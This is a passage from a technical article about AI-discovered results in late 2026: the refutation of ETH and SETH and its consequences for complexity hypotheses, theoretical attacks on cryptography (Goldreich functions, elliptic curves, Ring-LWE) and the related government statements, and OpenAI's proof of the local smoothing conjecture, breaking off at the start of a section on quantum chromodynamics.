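Szeider's hypothesis about $k \times k$ Clique and the assumption FPT ≠ W[1] both recover some bounds with logarithms in the exponent. Xiaoyu Li makes a sharper assumption about satisfiability itself. For a chosen constant $c > 0$, Li assumes that no randomized algorithm solves satisfiability in $2^{L/(\log L)^c}$ time, where $L$ is the total number of literals. Brunner and colleagues note that the new algorithms refute this hypothesis for $c < 1/2$ and leave it open for $c \ge 1/2$. Assuming it for $c$ slightly above 1/2 means assuming that the new running time is nearly optimal.

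With $c = 0.6$, Li's hypothesis would rule out a $2^{O(n)}$ algorithm for Graph Homomorphism, because the reduction in the table would turn it into a $2^{O(s/\log s)}$ algorithm for 3-SAT. It would also rule out a $2^{\sqrt N/\log N}$ algorithm for planar 3-SAT. But improving the saving from $\sqrt{\log L}$ to $\log L$ would refute the hypothesis for every $c < 1$, and Majdoddin's limit on grid algorithms like Anthropic's does not rule out such an improvement. The improvement would not affect SH. Building many results on a particular value of $c$ would be unwise so soon after the first algorithms of this kind appeared.

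Marek Cygan and colleagues earlier proposed the hypothesis about unlimited clause length, which still supports the quadratic bounds for strings. It is less useful as a replacement for ETH because researchers have no suitable sparsification lemma for long clauses, so they cannot extend it to most other problems.

Chukhin instead concludes that the refutations make it more important to prove lower bounds without any hypothesis. Such bounds are far out of reach for general computers. For now they exist only for restricted models, such as the fixed-depth circuits in Chukhin's theorem about OV.

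### How far to trust SH

SH could still hold if much better algorithms increased the saving from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $\log n$, $(\log n)^{100}$ or even $2^{\sqrt{\log n}}$, since each of these grows more slowly than every fixed power of $n$, but a saving of $n^{0.001}$ would refute it.

Majdoddin's limit of about $(\log n)^3$ for a wider family of merging methods means that no algorithm in that family can refute SH. The $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ limit that Dias and Lima proved for OpenAI's interpolation algorithm does not rule out a refutation, because an algorithm that took $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ time on all formulas would easily refute SH. Dias and Lima leave open where the algorithm's true running time lies between their limit and the proved running time, and their limit does not cover the version that uses parity checks.

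Another argument for SH is that its failure would have wide consequences. If SH were false, an ordinary computer could simulate $t$ steps of every nondeterministic machine in $2^{O(t^{1-\varepsilon})}$ time for some $\varepsilon > 0$. The usual translation from these machines to 3-SAT adds a logarithmic factor, which cancelled the saving of the new algorithms but would not cancel a saving of a power of $n$ in the exponent.

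Similar reasoning about ETH would have been misleading. Richard Lipton had conjectured that ordinary machines can simulate $t$ nondeterministic steps in $2^{\varepsilon t}$ time for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Strassle and Subercaseaux point out that this is false if the machines can consult a random oracle, a black box that gives fixed but random answers. Their simulation proves the conjecture for ordinary machines, even though the random-oracle result could have been taken as evidence against it.

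The other refutations of autumn 2026 are also a reason for caution. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* describes two theorems that had seemed to show that algebra could not help with its problem. For four vertices in a hypergraph whose edges join three, the task is to evaluate

$$\sum_{x,y,z,w} A_{xyz}\,B_{xyw}\,C_{xzw}\,D_{yzw},$$

where each variable takes $n$ values. The first theorem showed that the tensor rank of this sum is $n^4$, and the second that merging the tables in one fixed order takes about $n^4$ steps. The new algorithm avoids both limits much as Anthropic's does, by using different orders for different parts of the sum. Majdoddin's limits are theorems of the same kind, and they say nothing about algorithms outside the families they cover.

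Refuting SH would still require a much larger advance than these results. The algorithms for 3SUM and hypercliques reduce a polynomial running time by a factor of a small power of $n$, whereas refuting SH requires reducing the exponent itself by a factor of a power of $n$. I find no direct evidence that such an algorithm exists, but the failure to find one is the same sort of evidence that researchers had for ETH. According to *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree*, whether Weak ETH is reasonable is open to debate among theorists.

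If SH failed, many reductions would still give lower bounds, but weaker ones. For example, if the power index of satisfiability were 1/2 instead of 1, the reduction to planar 3-SAT would rule out $2^{O(N^{1/4-\varepsilon})}$ time instead of $2^{O(N^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$. Brunner and colleagues suggest that, if SH fails, we assume only that the index is above some positive constant. Even an index of 0 would leave open whether satisfiability has a quasipolynomial algorithm, one that takes $2^{(\log L)^c}$ time for some constant $c$. Such an algorithm would give every problem in NP a quasipolynomial algorithm, since translating a problem into satisfiability multiplies $\log L$ by at most a constant.

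## What the refutation means for cryptography

No cipher in everyday use relied on ETH, and neither company's algorithm helps an attacker against keys of realistic length. But the refutation disproves some stronger assumptions in theoretical cryptography. Within days, researchers used the new algorithms to attack the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, although their attacks save time only on keys far longer than anyone uses.

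### Why encryption does not rest on ETH

A cipher is secure if an attacker cannot find a randomly chosen key in any realistic amount of time. ETH concerns the worst case, so it could have been true even if only a few formulas of each size were hard, whereas a cipher with only a few hard keys would be useless. ETH also concerns how solving time grows with $n$, so it implies nothing about a key of exactly 128 bits. Nearly all encryption needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Even while researchers believed ETH, nobody could derive such a function from it.

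Encryption can be secure without fully exponential hardness. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and the exponent in the running time of the best factoring method grows roughly as the cube root of the key length. That is a much better attack than the new algorithms offer for 3-SAT. Users compensate with longer keys, and a 3,072-bit RSA key is about as hard to break as a 128-bit symmetric key.

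### AES-128 as a formula

AES-128 is a widely used cipher with a 128-bit key. An attacker who knows one plaintext and its ciphertext can write the search for the key as a 3-SAT formula, with a variable for every gate of the encryption circuit. Most of the gates are in the S-boxes, small tables that replace one byte with another. Encrypting a block takes 160 S-boxes, and preparing the key takes another 40. A compact S-box circuit has 113 gates, so the 200 S-boxes contribute 22,600 variables, and the other steps add several thousand.

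Trying every key takes $2^{128}$ encryptions, because the key determines the value of every gate. The bound for a SAT algorithm depends on the total number of variables $N$. With $N = 22{,}600$ and the hidden constant set to 1, the two companies' better bound, the one for formulas with few clauses, is

$$2^{N/\sqrt{\log_2 N}} \approx 2^{5{,}940}.$$

An algorithm would have to reduce the exponent by a factor of about 177 to beat trying every key, but $\sqrt{\log_2 N}$ is only 3.8. Even a $2^{\sqrt N}$ algorithm, which would be a much bigger breakthrough than the refutation of ETH, would take about $2^{150}$ steps on this formula.

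Encodings with longer clauses need fewer variables. If only the eight output bits of each S-box have variables, $N$ is 1,600 and the same bound is about $2^{490}$. If anyone found a $2^{\sqrt N}$ algorithm that could handle those clauses, it would need only $2^{40}$ steps, and the choice of encoding would matter a great deal.

Cryptanalysts usually make progress against a cipher by exploiting its particular structure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published three months before the refutation, describes a new attack of this kind on a version of AES with fewer rounds. The attack does not affect any system in use.

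The limit for branching programs also applies here. By this route, the new algorithms invert a function of $n$ secret bits in subexponential time only if the number of gates in its circuit grows more slowly than $n\sqrt{\log n}$. Theoretical cryptographers have proposed functions that meet this condition.

### Goldreich's one-way functions

In 2000 Oded Goldreich proposed a one-way function in which each output bit depends on a constant number $d$ of input bits. A graph determines which input bits go with each output bit, and every output bit applies the same small rule to its inputs. A popular rule with $d = 5$ is

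$$x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 \oplus (x_4 \land x_5),$$

where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2.

Inverting such a function is a k-SAT problem with $k = d$. If an output bit is 1, its five inputs cannot have any of the 16 settings, out of 32, for which the rule gives 0. One clause rules out each of these settings. For example, $(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3 \lor x_4 \lor x_5)$ rules out all zeros. A function with $n$ input bits and $n$ output bits therefore becomes a 5-SAT formula with $n$ variables and $16n$ clauses. The new algorithms count its solutions in $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ time, and finding one takes about $n$ more counts.

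This refutes every assumption that inverting a function of this kind takes $2^{cn}$ time for some constant $c > 0$. Because the algorithms work on all formulas, they work on the random inputs that matter in cryptography.

Goldreich recommended expander graphs, in which any small set of output bits depends on many different input bits, so an attacker who guesses a few input bits learns very little about the rest. James Cook, Omid Etesami, Rachel Miller and Luca Trevisan proved in 2009 that a class of backtracking algorithms takes exponential time on functions built from these graphs. Their theorem is still true, but it does not cover the new algorithms, which do not backtrack. OpenAI's algorithm was also designed to work on expander graphs.

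The attack works only if $d$ is constant. If $d$ grows in proportion to $\log n$, even a rule with a small circuit leads to about $n\log n$ variables, and the saving disappears, as it did for the connectivity problems that Gaspers studied.

### Assumptions that survive

Cryptographers and complexity theorists use the word "subexponential" differently. In cryptography, a function with subexponential security resists attackers running in time $2^{n^\varepsilon}$, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms do not contradict this for any $\varepsilon < 1$, just as they do not contradict Weak ETH. They also do not contradict weaker assumptions, such as resistance to all polynomial-time attackers.

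Most theoretical constructions need at most $2^{n^\varepsilon}$ security. For example, in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that it still runs but hides how it works. One of their assumptions is about functions like Goldreich's, and it requires only this level of security.

Benny Applebaum, Yuval Ishai and Eyal Kushilevitz showed in 2004 that many ordinary one-way functions can be converted into one-way functions where each output bit depends on only four input bits. The conversion lengthens the input, so if $n$ bits become $N = n^2$ bits, for example, $2^{cn}$ security becomes $2^{c\sqrt N}$ security. The converted functions therefore never had the fully exponential security that the refutation rules out.

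There is a precedent for losing only the exponential version of an assumption. In 2000 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ algorithm for learning parity with noise, the problem of solving linear equations modulo 2 when some of the answers are wrong. Cryptographers kept building on the problem and chose larger parameters.

### Elliptic curves

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, October 27, 2026) noted that an attack on encryption would require further arguments. By October 29, researchers in Bochum had such an argument for elliptic curves.

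In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a whole number $x$ and the public key is the point $xP$, where $P$ is a fixed point on a curve. Finding $x$ from $xP$ is the discrete logarithm problem. For a curve over a field of $b$-bit numbers, the best general attack, Pollard's rho method, takes about $2^{b/2}$ steps, or $2^{128}$ for the common curve P-256. Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys because no subexponential attack on general curves was known.

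The Bochum preprint, by Akshima, Eike Kiltz and others, has an expected running time of

$$2^{O(b/(\log b)^{1/4})},$$

as reported in Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. The fourth root is what index calculus, a standard approach to discrete logarithms, would give. An attacker collects about $2^{b/m}$ points and tries to write other points as sums of $m$ of them. If each attempt is a SAT problem of size about $mb$, the exponent is of order

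$$\frac bm + \frac{mb}{\sqrt{\log b}}.$$

The two terms balance when $m = (\log b)^{1/4}$, and both are then $b/(\log b)^{1/4}$.

If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2, this bound is about $2^{152}$ for P-256, which is worse than Pollard's method. The bound is better than Pollard's only when $b$ exceeds 65,536. If the constant is 2, $b$ would have to exceed $2^{256}$.

Two more preprints followed. Kaarelson's, whose second version is dated November 1, uses Anthropic's counting method, and the Bochum group's uses OpenAI's. On November 24, Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren posted a version that uses no randomness to the IACR preprint archive. It assumes OpenAI's construction for contracting tensor networks.

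The last of these led to posts on social media that ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature scheme, had been broken. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, Satoru Kanno (菅野), chief technology officer of the Japanese company GMO Connect, checked this by applying the preprint's procedure to P-256. Kanno reports that a single step, which runs through combinations, already takes far more work than Pollard's entire attack, so there is no reason to lower the estimate of 128 bits of security. Kanno does not rule out that a different way of counting could be faster, and could not confirm from public information the preprint's statement that Lean had checked all its theorems.

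### Lattices

Many newer systems designed to withstand quantum computers rely on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations whose answers contain small errors. In the Ring-LWE version, the secret is a polynomial $s$ with $n$ coefficients. The attacker sees a random polynomial $a$ and the value $as + e$, where $e$ has small random coefficients, with all arithmetic modulo a number $q$.

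*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes an attack on this problem when every coefficient of $s$ is 0 or 1. The document, dated November 21, lists its author as ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart.

The attack keeps only as many bits as it needs to identify the secret. Suppose each error can take $W$ values and $q$ is a power of two. The attacker reduces everything modulo a smaller power of two, $2^r$, that is at least $4W$. A wrong secret then fits the equations with such low probability that the chance of any wrong secret fitting is at most $2^{-n}$. With eight possible errors, five bits per coefficient are enough, however large $q$ is. The problem becomes a tensor network with $O(nr)$ edges, and OpenAI's contraction theorem gives a running time of

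$$2^{O(nr/\sqrt{\log(nr)})}.$$

This is subexponential in $n$ only if $\log W$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$. If the range of errors grows as a power of $n$, then $r$ is proportional to $\log n$ and the exponent is larger than $n$. Smart does not claim a practical attack and calls the sizes at which the underlying algorithm starts to help "astronomical".

### Fine-grained cryptography

Ordinary cryptography is designed so that no attacker could break it in a lifetime. Fine-grained cryptography requires only a smaller gap between the work of an honest user and that of an attacker, such as $N$ steps versus $N^2$. This allows it to be based on assumptions about problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. Some of these assumptions follow from SETH, so they lost that support when SETH was refuted.

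In 2017 Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen, Manuel Sabin and Prashant Vasudevan used Orthogonal Vectors (OV) in this way. A hard problem in the worst case is not enough for cryptography, so they turned OV into a polynomial that is hard to evaluate on random inputs. For lists of $N$ vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ with $d$ coordinates each, let

$$f(u,v) = \sum_{i,j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{d}\,(1 - u_{i\ell}\,v_{j\ell}) \pmod p,$$

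where $p$ is a prime larger than $N^2$. If all coordinates are 0 or 1, a product is 1 when the two vectors are orthogonal and 0 otherwise, so $f$ counts the orthogonal pairs. The formula also makes sense when the coordinates are arbitrary numbers modulo $p$.

Suppose a program could evaluate $f$ quickly on random inputs. To evaluate it on a particular input $z$, choose a random $w$ and run the program on $z+w$, $z+2w$, $z+3w$ and so on. Each of these inputs is random by itself. Since $f$ has degree at most $2d$, its values at $2d+1$ such points determine its value at $z$. A fast program for random inputs would therefore solve OV in the worst case. (If the program sometimes errs, the method needs extra points and error correction.)

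Ball and his colleagues used this to design proofs of work, puzzles whose solution shows that someone has spent a certain amount of computing time. They also pointed out that random puzzles could serve as a public test of SETH, because anyone who solved them fast enough would cast doubt on it. A proof eventually refuted SETH, so nobody had to solve the puzzles.

SETH no longer supports the hardness of the OV puzzles, but the older hypothesis about satisfiability with unlimited clause length still does when $d$ is a power of $\log N$. Ball and his colleagues also built versions on the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths conjectures. Those conjectures are now false too, so the proof that these versions are hard no longer holds. This does not by itself give a faster way to solve them, because the reductions show only that a fast algorithm for the puzzles would give one for the underlying problems,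 and the converse is unknown.

### The December 2026 statement

On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems. Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had told it about discoveries that affect some encryption in use today. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that it was at first unclear whether the NSA meant the lattice work.

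The American government gave mixed signals about the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes the NSA's notice as calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said jointly that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography and to make it easier to replace one algorithm with another.

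On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery concerned algorithms in use and was separate from Anthropic's lattice research. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he said, but he would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the risk could be serious but said it was not imminent, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

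On December 5 the two companies confirmed the discoveries were theirs. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

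Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected algorithms. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) adds that they have not said whether the discoveries break those algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) guesses that the discoveries concern 256-bit elliptic curves and that the NSA already knew of the weakness, but offers no direct evidence.

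The joint statement does not mention ETH, but a short reader-submitted item on Root.cz suggests a connection. It proposes that the elliptic-curve preprints might explain why the NSA still accepts the larger curves P-384 and P-521 but not P-256. The published preprints are poor support for this guess, since none estimates how much computation an attack on P-256 would take, and 菅野 found that the method in the November 24 preprint would be slower than Pollard's. It is unknown whether the undisclosed work uses any of the same ideas.

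## The results on wave equations and quantum field theory

OpenAI announced the refutation of ETH together with results from two other fields. Its model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. This conjecture limits how strongly waves can focus on average over time. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. In physics, the model proved that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object.

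### How waves focus

The wave equation is $\partial_t^2 u = \Delta u$, where $u(x,t)$ is the height of the wave and $\Delta u$ is the sum of its second derivatives in the $d$ directions of space. A wave that is low and spread out at the start can later become very high near one point.

Suppose a wave in three-dimensional space starts as a spherical shell with radius about 1, thickness $1/R$ and height 1, and moves inwards. When the shell's radius has shrunk to $s$, its volume is about $s^2/R$. The wave's energy is conserved, so the square of its height times the volume stays roughly constant, and the height is about $1/s$. At the centre, the wave fills a ball of radius $1/R$ and has height $R$.

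Mathematicians measure the size of a wave by its $L^p$ norm,

$$\|u\|_p = \Big(\int |u|^p\,dx\Big)^{1/p}.$$

A larger $p$ gives more weight to high peaks. With $p=3$, the integral over the shell is about

$$\frac{1}{s^3}\cdot\frac{s^2}{R} = \frac{1}{sR}.$$

It starts at $1/R$ and reaches 1 when $s = 1/R$, so at the moment of focus the norm is $R^{1/3}$ times its initial value. But this moment is very short. Integrating over time as well gives

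$$\int_{1/R}^{1}\frac{ds}{sR} = \frac{\ln R}{R},$$

so the norm over space and time is only about $(\ln R)^{1/3}$ times the initial norm. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Thickness of the shell | Growth at the moment of focus | Growth averaged over time |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 10 | 1.9 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 100 | 2.4 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 10,000 | 3.0 |

### Sogge's conjecture

Analysts express such growth in derivatives. Differentiating a wave that varies over distances of $1/R$ multiplies it by about $R$, so growth by a factor of $R^{1/3}$ counts as losing a third of a derivative. Juan Peral proved in 1980 that, for $p \ge 2$, a wave can lose at most $(d-1)(1/2-1/p)$ derivatives at any fixed time. When $d=3$ and $p=3$, this maximum is $1/3$, which equals the shell's loss.

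In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that averaging over time recovers $1/p$ of a derivative, apart from an arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$, whenever $p \ge 2d/(d-1)$. For a wave that starts from rest with shape $f$, the conjecture is

$$\|u\|_{L^p(\mathbb{R}^d\times[1,2])} \le C_\varepsilon\,\|f\|_{W^{s,p}}, \qquad s = (d-1)\Big(\frac12-\frac1p\Big)-\frac1p+\varepsilon.$$

The norm on the right measures $f$ together with $s$ of its derivatives, and an initial velocity adds a similar term.

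When $d=3$ and $p=3$, the loss at a fixed time and the gain from averaging are both $1/3$, which leaves $s=\varepsilon$. On average over time, no wave of frequency $R$ can grow by a factor of more than $C_\varepsilon R^\varepsilon$. The shell's factor of $(\ln R)^{1/3}$ is within this bound, but it increases without limit as $R$ grows, so the bound cannot be a constant.

The exponent $2d/(d-1)$ is 4 in two dimensions, 3 in three and $8/3$ in four. When $p$ equals this critical value, the shell contributes the same amount to the integral each time it halves its distance from the centre. For larger $p$, most of the integral comes from the last moment before the shell focuses.

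A single shell is easy to calculate, but a general wave is harder because it is a sum of many pieces travelling in different directions. Proving the conjecture means showing that no arrangement of these pieces stays focused for too long.

### From waves to Kakeya sets

Sogge (2026), in *The Work of Hong Wang*, describes a tower of four conjectures, each of which implies the next in the same dimension:

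$$\text{local smoothing} \Rightarrow \text{Bochner–Riesz} \Rightarrow \text{restriction} \Rightarrow \text{Kakeya}.$$

The Bochner–Riesz conjecture is about rebuilding a function from its frequencies. The simplest method keeps all frequencies up to some $N$ and lets $N$ grow. Charles Fefferman proved in 1971 that in two or more dimensions this works for every function in $L^p$ only when $p=2$. Another method fades the frequencies out gradually by multiplying the part with frequency $\xi$ by $(1-|\xi/N|^2)^\delta$. The conjecture gives the smallest $\delta$ needed for each $p$. In dimension $d=3$ with $p=3$, any positive $\delta$ should be enough.

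This follows from local smoothing because the fading operator is a weighted average of waves at different times. For $N=1$,

$$S^\delta = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} m_\delta(t)\,e^{it}\,e^{-it\sqrt{-\Delta}}\,dt,$$

where $e^{-it\sqrt{-\Delta}}$ lets a wave travel for time $t$ and the weight $m_\delta(t)$ is at most of order $(1+|t|)^{-1-\delta}$. A good bound on waves averaged over time therefore gives a good bound on $S^\delta$.

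Elias Stein's restriction conjecture concerns the Fourier transform, which gives the amount of each frequency in a function. For a general function, the transform's values on a sphere are meaningless, because changing them does not change the function. For functions in $L^p$ with $p$ close enough to 1, however, the sphere's curvature gives these values a meaning. The conjecture is that they have a meaning in $d$ dimensions for every $p < 2d/(d+1)$, a bound of $3/2$ when $d = 3$. Terence Tao proved in 1999 that the Bochner–Riesz conjecture implies the restriction conjecture.

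A Kakeya set is a compact set that contains a unit line segment in every direction. A disc of diameter 1 is an example in the plane, but Abram Besicovitch showed in 1919 that a Kakeya set can have area zero. In a later version of the construction, one cuts a triangle from its top vertex to its base, slides the two halves together so that they overlap, and repeats this with thinner and thinner pieces. After $\ell$ steps there are $2^\ell$ pieces, with a total area of about $1/\ell$.

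The Kakeya conjecture is that such a set must still have full dimension $d$. In one version, the volume of the set thickened by $\delta$ shrinks more slowly than any fixed positive power of $\delta$ as $\delta$ goes to 0. For example, twenty steps of Besicovitch's construction make the pieces about a million times thinner but reduce the area only to about a twentieth.

A wave can travel along a thin tube for some time without spreading much. If tubes in many directions fitted into a very small volume, the sum of the waves sent along them could be very large there, so a bound on that sum limits how tightly the tubes can overlap. Sogge credits Jean Bourgain with proving that the restriction conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture.

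### What analysts had already proved

In the plane, analysts had proved the last three conjectures in the tower by the early 1970s. Local smoothing took until 2019, when Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it for $d=2$. They split a wave into pieces $u_j$ by direction and showed that

$$\Big\|\sum_j u_j\Big\|_4 \le C_\varepsilon R^\varepsilon\,\Big\|\Big(\sum_j |u_j|^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big\|_4$$

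over space and time. The pieces therefore add up almost as if they had random signs. This square function estimate was stronger than the conjecture required.

In higher dimensions, all four conjectures were open until 2025. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl then proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, in three papers totaling more than 300 pages. Wang received the Fields Medal in July 2026. In September, a month before OpenAI's announcement, Sogge wrote that she had "closed the door in two dimensions and opened it in higher dimensions".

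Mathematicians also made partial progress on local smoothing itself. In 2000, Thomas Wolff obtained the full gain in the plane for $p>74$ and introduced a method, now called decoupling, that others refined over the next fifteen years. In three dimensions, Bourgain and Ciprian Demeter's decoupling theorem gave the full gain for $p \ge 4$. Gan, He, Li and Wu extended this to $p \ge 10/3$; the conjectured range is $p \ge 3$.

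The bound of $10/3$ was a serious obstacle because their theorem also covers waves on curved spaces, where some examples show that $10/3$ is the true limit. A proof that reached 3 therefore had to use something special about flat space. The fullest expert account of how OpenAI's proof does this is *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (2026) by Xiangyu Wang, who had earlier refined Gan and colleagues' method in even dimensions.

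OpenAI's model seems to have reached the three-dimensional case first. *The square function estimate for the cone in four dimensions* (2026) cites an OpenAI manuscript on critical local smoothing in three dimensions dated September 24. The proof for all dimensions followed on October 18, according to DoNews's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), and the manuscript of that proof is dated October 25.

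爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, called Hong Wang and Zahl's breakthrough a special case of the new result. This is true of their theorem that every Kakeya set in three dimensions has full dimension. But they also proved stronger theorems about collections of tubes, including some where many tubes point in nearly the same direction, and these do not follow from the Kakeya conjecture alone.

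### The strategy of the proof

The main step treats one band of frequencies at a time. For waves with frequencies of size about $R$ and the critical exponent $p_c = 2d/(d-1)$, OpenAI's manuscript proves

$$\|u\|_{L^{p_c}(\mathbb{R}^d\times[1,2])} \le C\,(\log R)^{2/p_c}\,\|f\|_{p_c}.$$

In three dimensions the factor is $(\log R)^{2/3}$, and the shell requires a factor of at least $(\log R)^{1/3}$. Both grow more slowly than any positive power of $R$, so summing over all the bands loses only $\varepsilon$ of a derivative. Standard interpolation then extends the estimate to the other values of $p$.

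Most earlier proofs used induction on scales. They split a wave into pieces by direction, bounded the pieces at one scale, and used an inequality to carry the bound to the next scale. OpenAI's proof instead tracks a single quantity defined for the whole wave.

It starts with a filter. Shifting the simple wave $e^{ikx}$ by an imaginary distance $-iq$ gives

$$e^{ik(x-iq)} = e^{kq}\,e^{ikx},$$

which is the same wave multiplied by a real number that depends on its frequency. With shifts along the paths of light rays, this number becomes a Gaussian weight. It keeps waves that travel close to a chosen direction and suppresses the rest. The filter's settings become new variables, two for each coordinate of space and time. In three dimensions there are four such coordinates, so the proof works with twelve variables in all.

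From the filtered waves, the proof builds a positive semidefinite matrix at every point of this larger space. Each column of the matrix obeys a conservation law, meaning that what flows into a small region also flows out. One diagonal entry, the density $\mu$, is the squared size of the filtered wave. The proof adds the waves before squaring them, and for two waves $a$ and $b$,

$$|a+b|^2 = |a|^2+|b|^2+2\,\mathrm{Re}(a\bar b).$$

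The last term describes their interference. Squaring the waves separately would lose it, but here it even satisfies a conservation law of its own.

### Where the critical exponent comes from

The next step introduces what DoNews calls a newly constructed auxiliary equation. For a fixed time and fixed values of its two extra variables, the remaining variables form a space called a fibre. On each fibre the proof solves an equation of the form

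$$\det H(B+u) = c\,\mu.$$

Here $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives, $B$ is a known background function, and the unknown $u$, which no longer denotes the wave, is zero at the boundary and negative inside. Equations that prescribe the determinant of such a matrix are called Monge–Ampère equations. Each space coordinate and its two extra variables form three of the four components of a quaternion. $H$ then has one row per quaternion, and its determinant behaves like a product of $d$ factors instead of $3d$.

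The background supplies one of the factors. The other $d-1$ come from $u$, so the depth $-u$ is of order $\mu^{1/(d-1)}$. The proof defines an energy by multiplying the depth by the density and integrating:

$$\mu^{1/(d-1)}\cdot\mu = \mu^{d/(d-1)}.$$

Since $\mu$ is the square of a wave, this is the wave's size raised to the critical exponent, $2d/(d-1)$. In three dimensions the depth is of order $\mu^{1/2}$, and the product is $\mu^{3/2}$, the cube of the wave's size.

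The conservation laws now control how the energy varies from one fibre to another. Let $\tau$ be the pair of extra variables attached to time. After a correction that cancels a term of unknown sign, the energy $F$ satisfies

$$\Delta F \le \frac{C}{|\tau|^2}\,e^{-cR|\tau|}\,F,$$

where $\Delta$ acts on the time $t$ and the two components of $\tau$. The right side is tiny unless $|\tau|$ is close to $1/R$ or smaller. When $|\tau|$ is about $1/R$, the filter is broad, and $F$ is comparable to the integral of the wave's size to the critical power at time $t$.

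To compare a later time with time 0, the argument goes from $|\tau| \approx 1/R$ out to $|\tau| = 1$ and back. A radially symmetric solution of $\Delta F = 0$ in two dimensions has the form $a + b\log|\tau|$, so each direction contributes a factor of $\log R$. Both factors appear in an integral of the $p_c$-th power, so taking the $p_c$-th root gives a factor of $(\log R)^{2/p_c}$ in the norm.

Parts of this argument had a precedent in Denis Serre's work on compensated integrability. For a positive semidefinite matrix field $A$ with divergence-free columns in a convex region, Serre bounded the integral of $(\det A)^{1/(d-1)}$ by the flow through the boundary. If $A$ is the identity matrix, this is the classical bound on a region's volume in terms of its surface area. Like OpenAI's proof, Serre's solves a Monge–Ampère equation, and the exponent arises in the same way. OpenAI's proof differs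 in that it works fibre by fibre and replaces ordinary second derivatives with the quaternionic matrix $H$.

The proof relies on flat space because it uses imaginary shifts. In flat space, a wave is a sum of exact exponentials, which still make sense when the coordinates are complex numbers. On a curved space, these exponentials are no longer exact solutions, and the conservation law fails in this form. The proof can therefore reach $p=3$ in flat three-dimensional space without contradicting the curved-space examples that stop at $10/3$.

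### The Lean proof and the response of harmonic analysts

OpenAI had a Lean formalization on October 19, one day after the model found the proof. The formal statement should be easier to check than the one for ETH, because it concerns integrals and Fourier transforms, which the shared library Mathlib already defines, and needs no model of a computer. Human mathematicians had already proved the chain of implications from local smoothing down to Kakeya, so the other three conjectures follow whether or not OpenAI's Lean files include those implications.

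Xiangyu Wang calls the approach the "coherent energy" method and suggests one possible reason for its success. Each inequality in an induction on scales may lose information about cancellation between waves, whereas the central calculation in OpenAI's proof is an exact identity, and the only term later discarded has a favourable sign. This explanation fits the history of the problem, since earlier methods came close to the critical exponent without reaching it.

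爱范儿 predicted that mathematicians would now spend their time verifying AI proofs instead of looking for proofs. Wang's paper, by contrast, explains quaternionic Monge–Ampère equations to harmonic analysts, who rarely meet them, and relates the new filter to the wave packets they already use. Wang wrote these explanations with help from ChatGPT and Claude.

Other papers now use or cite OpenAI's manuscripts. *The square function estimate for the cone in four dimensions* refers to lemmas in the September manuscript and models one of its decompositions on a companion paper. In the plane, the square function estimate came first and local smoothing followed from it. In three dimensions the order is now reversed. *A Kakeya estimate for sticky sets using a planebrush* (November 2026) cites the proof for all dimensions. It continues the older geometric study of how tubes overlap, where questions beyond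 the dimension of Kakeya sets remain open.

### What it means for a quantum field theory to exist

OpenAI announced its physics result under the heading "Existence of quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model". Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) describes quarks and the gluons that bind them into protons and neutrons. Physicists have tested it for fifty years, mostly with approximations, but nobody had proved that these approximations converge to a consistent theory.

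One standard approximation replaces space and time with a grid of spacing $a$. Without quarks, the theory is then a probability distribution over matrices. Each link of the grid carries a $3\times3$ matrix from the group SU(3), and the probability of a configuration is proportional to

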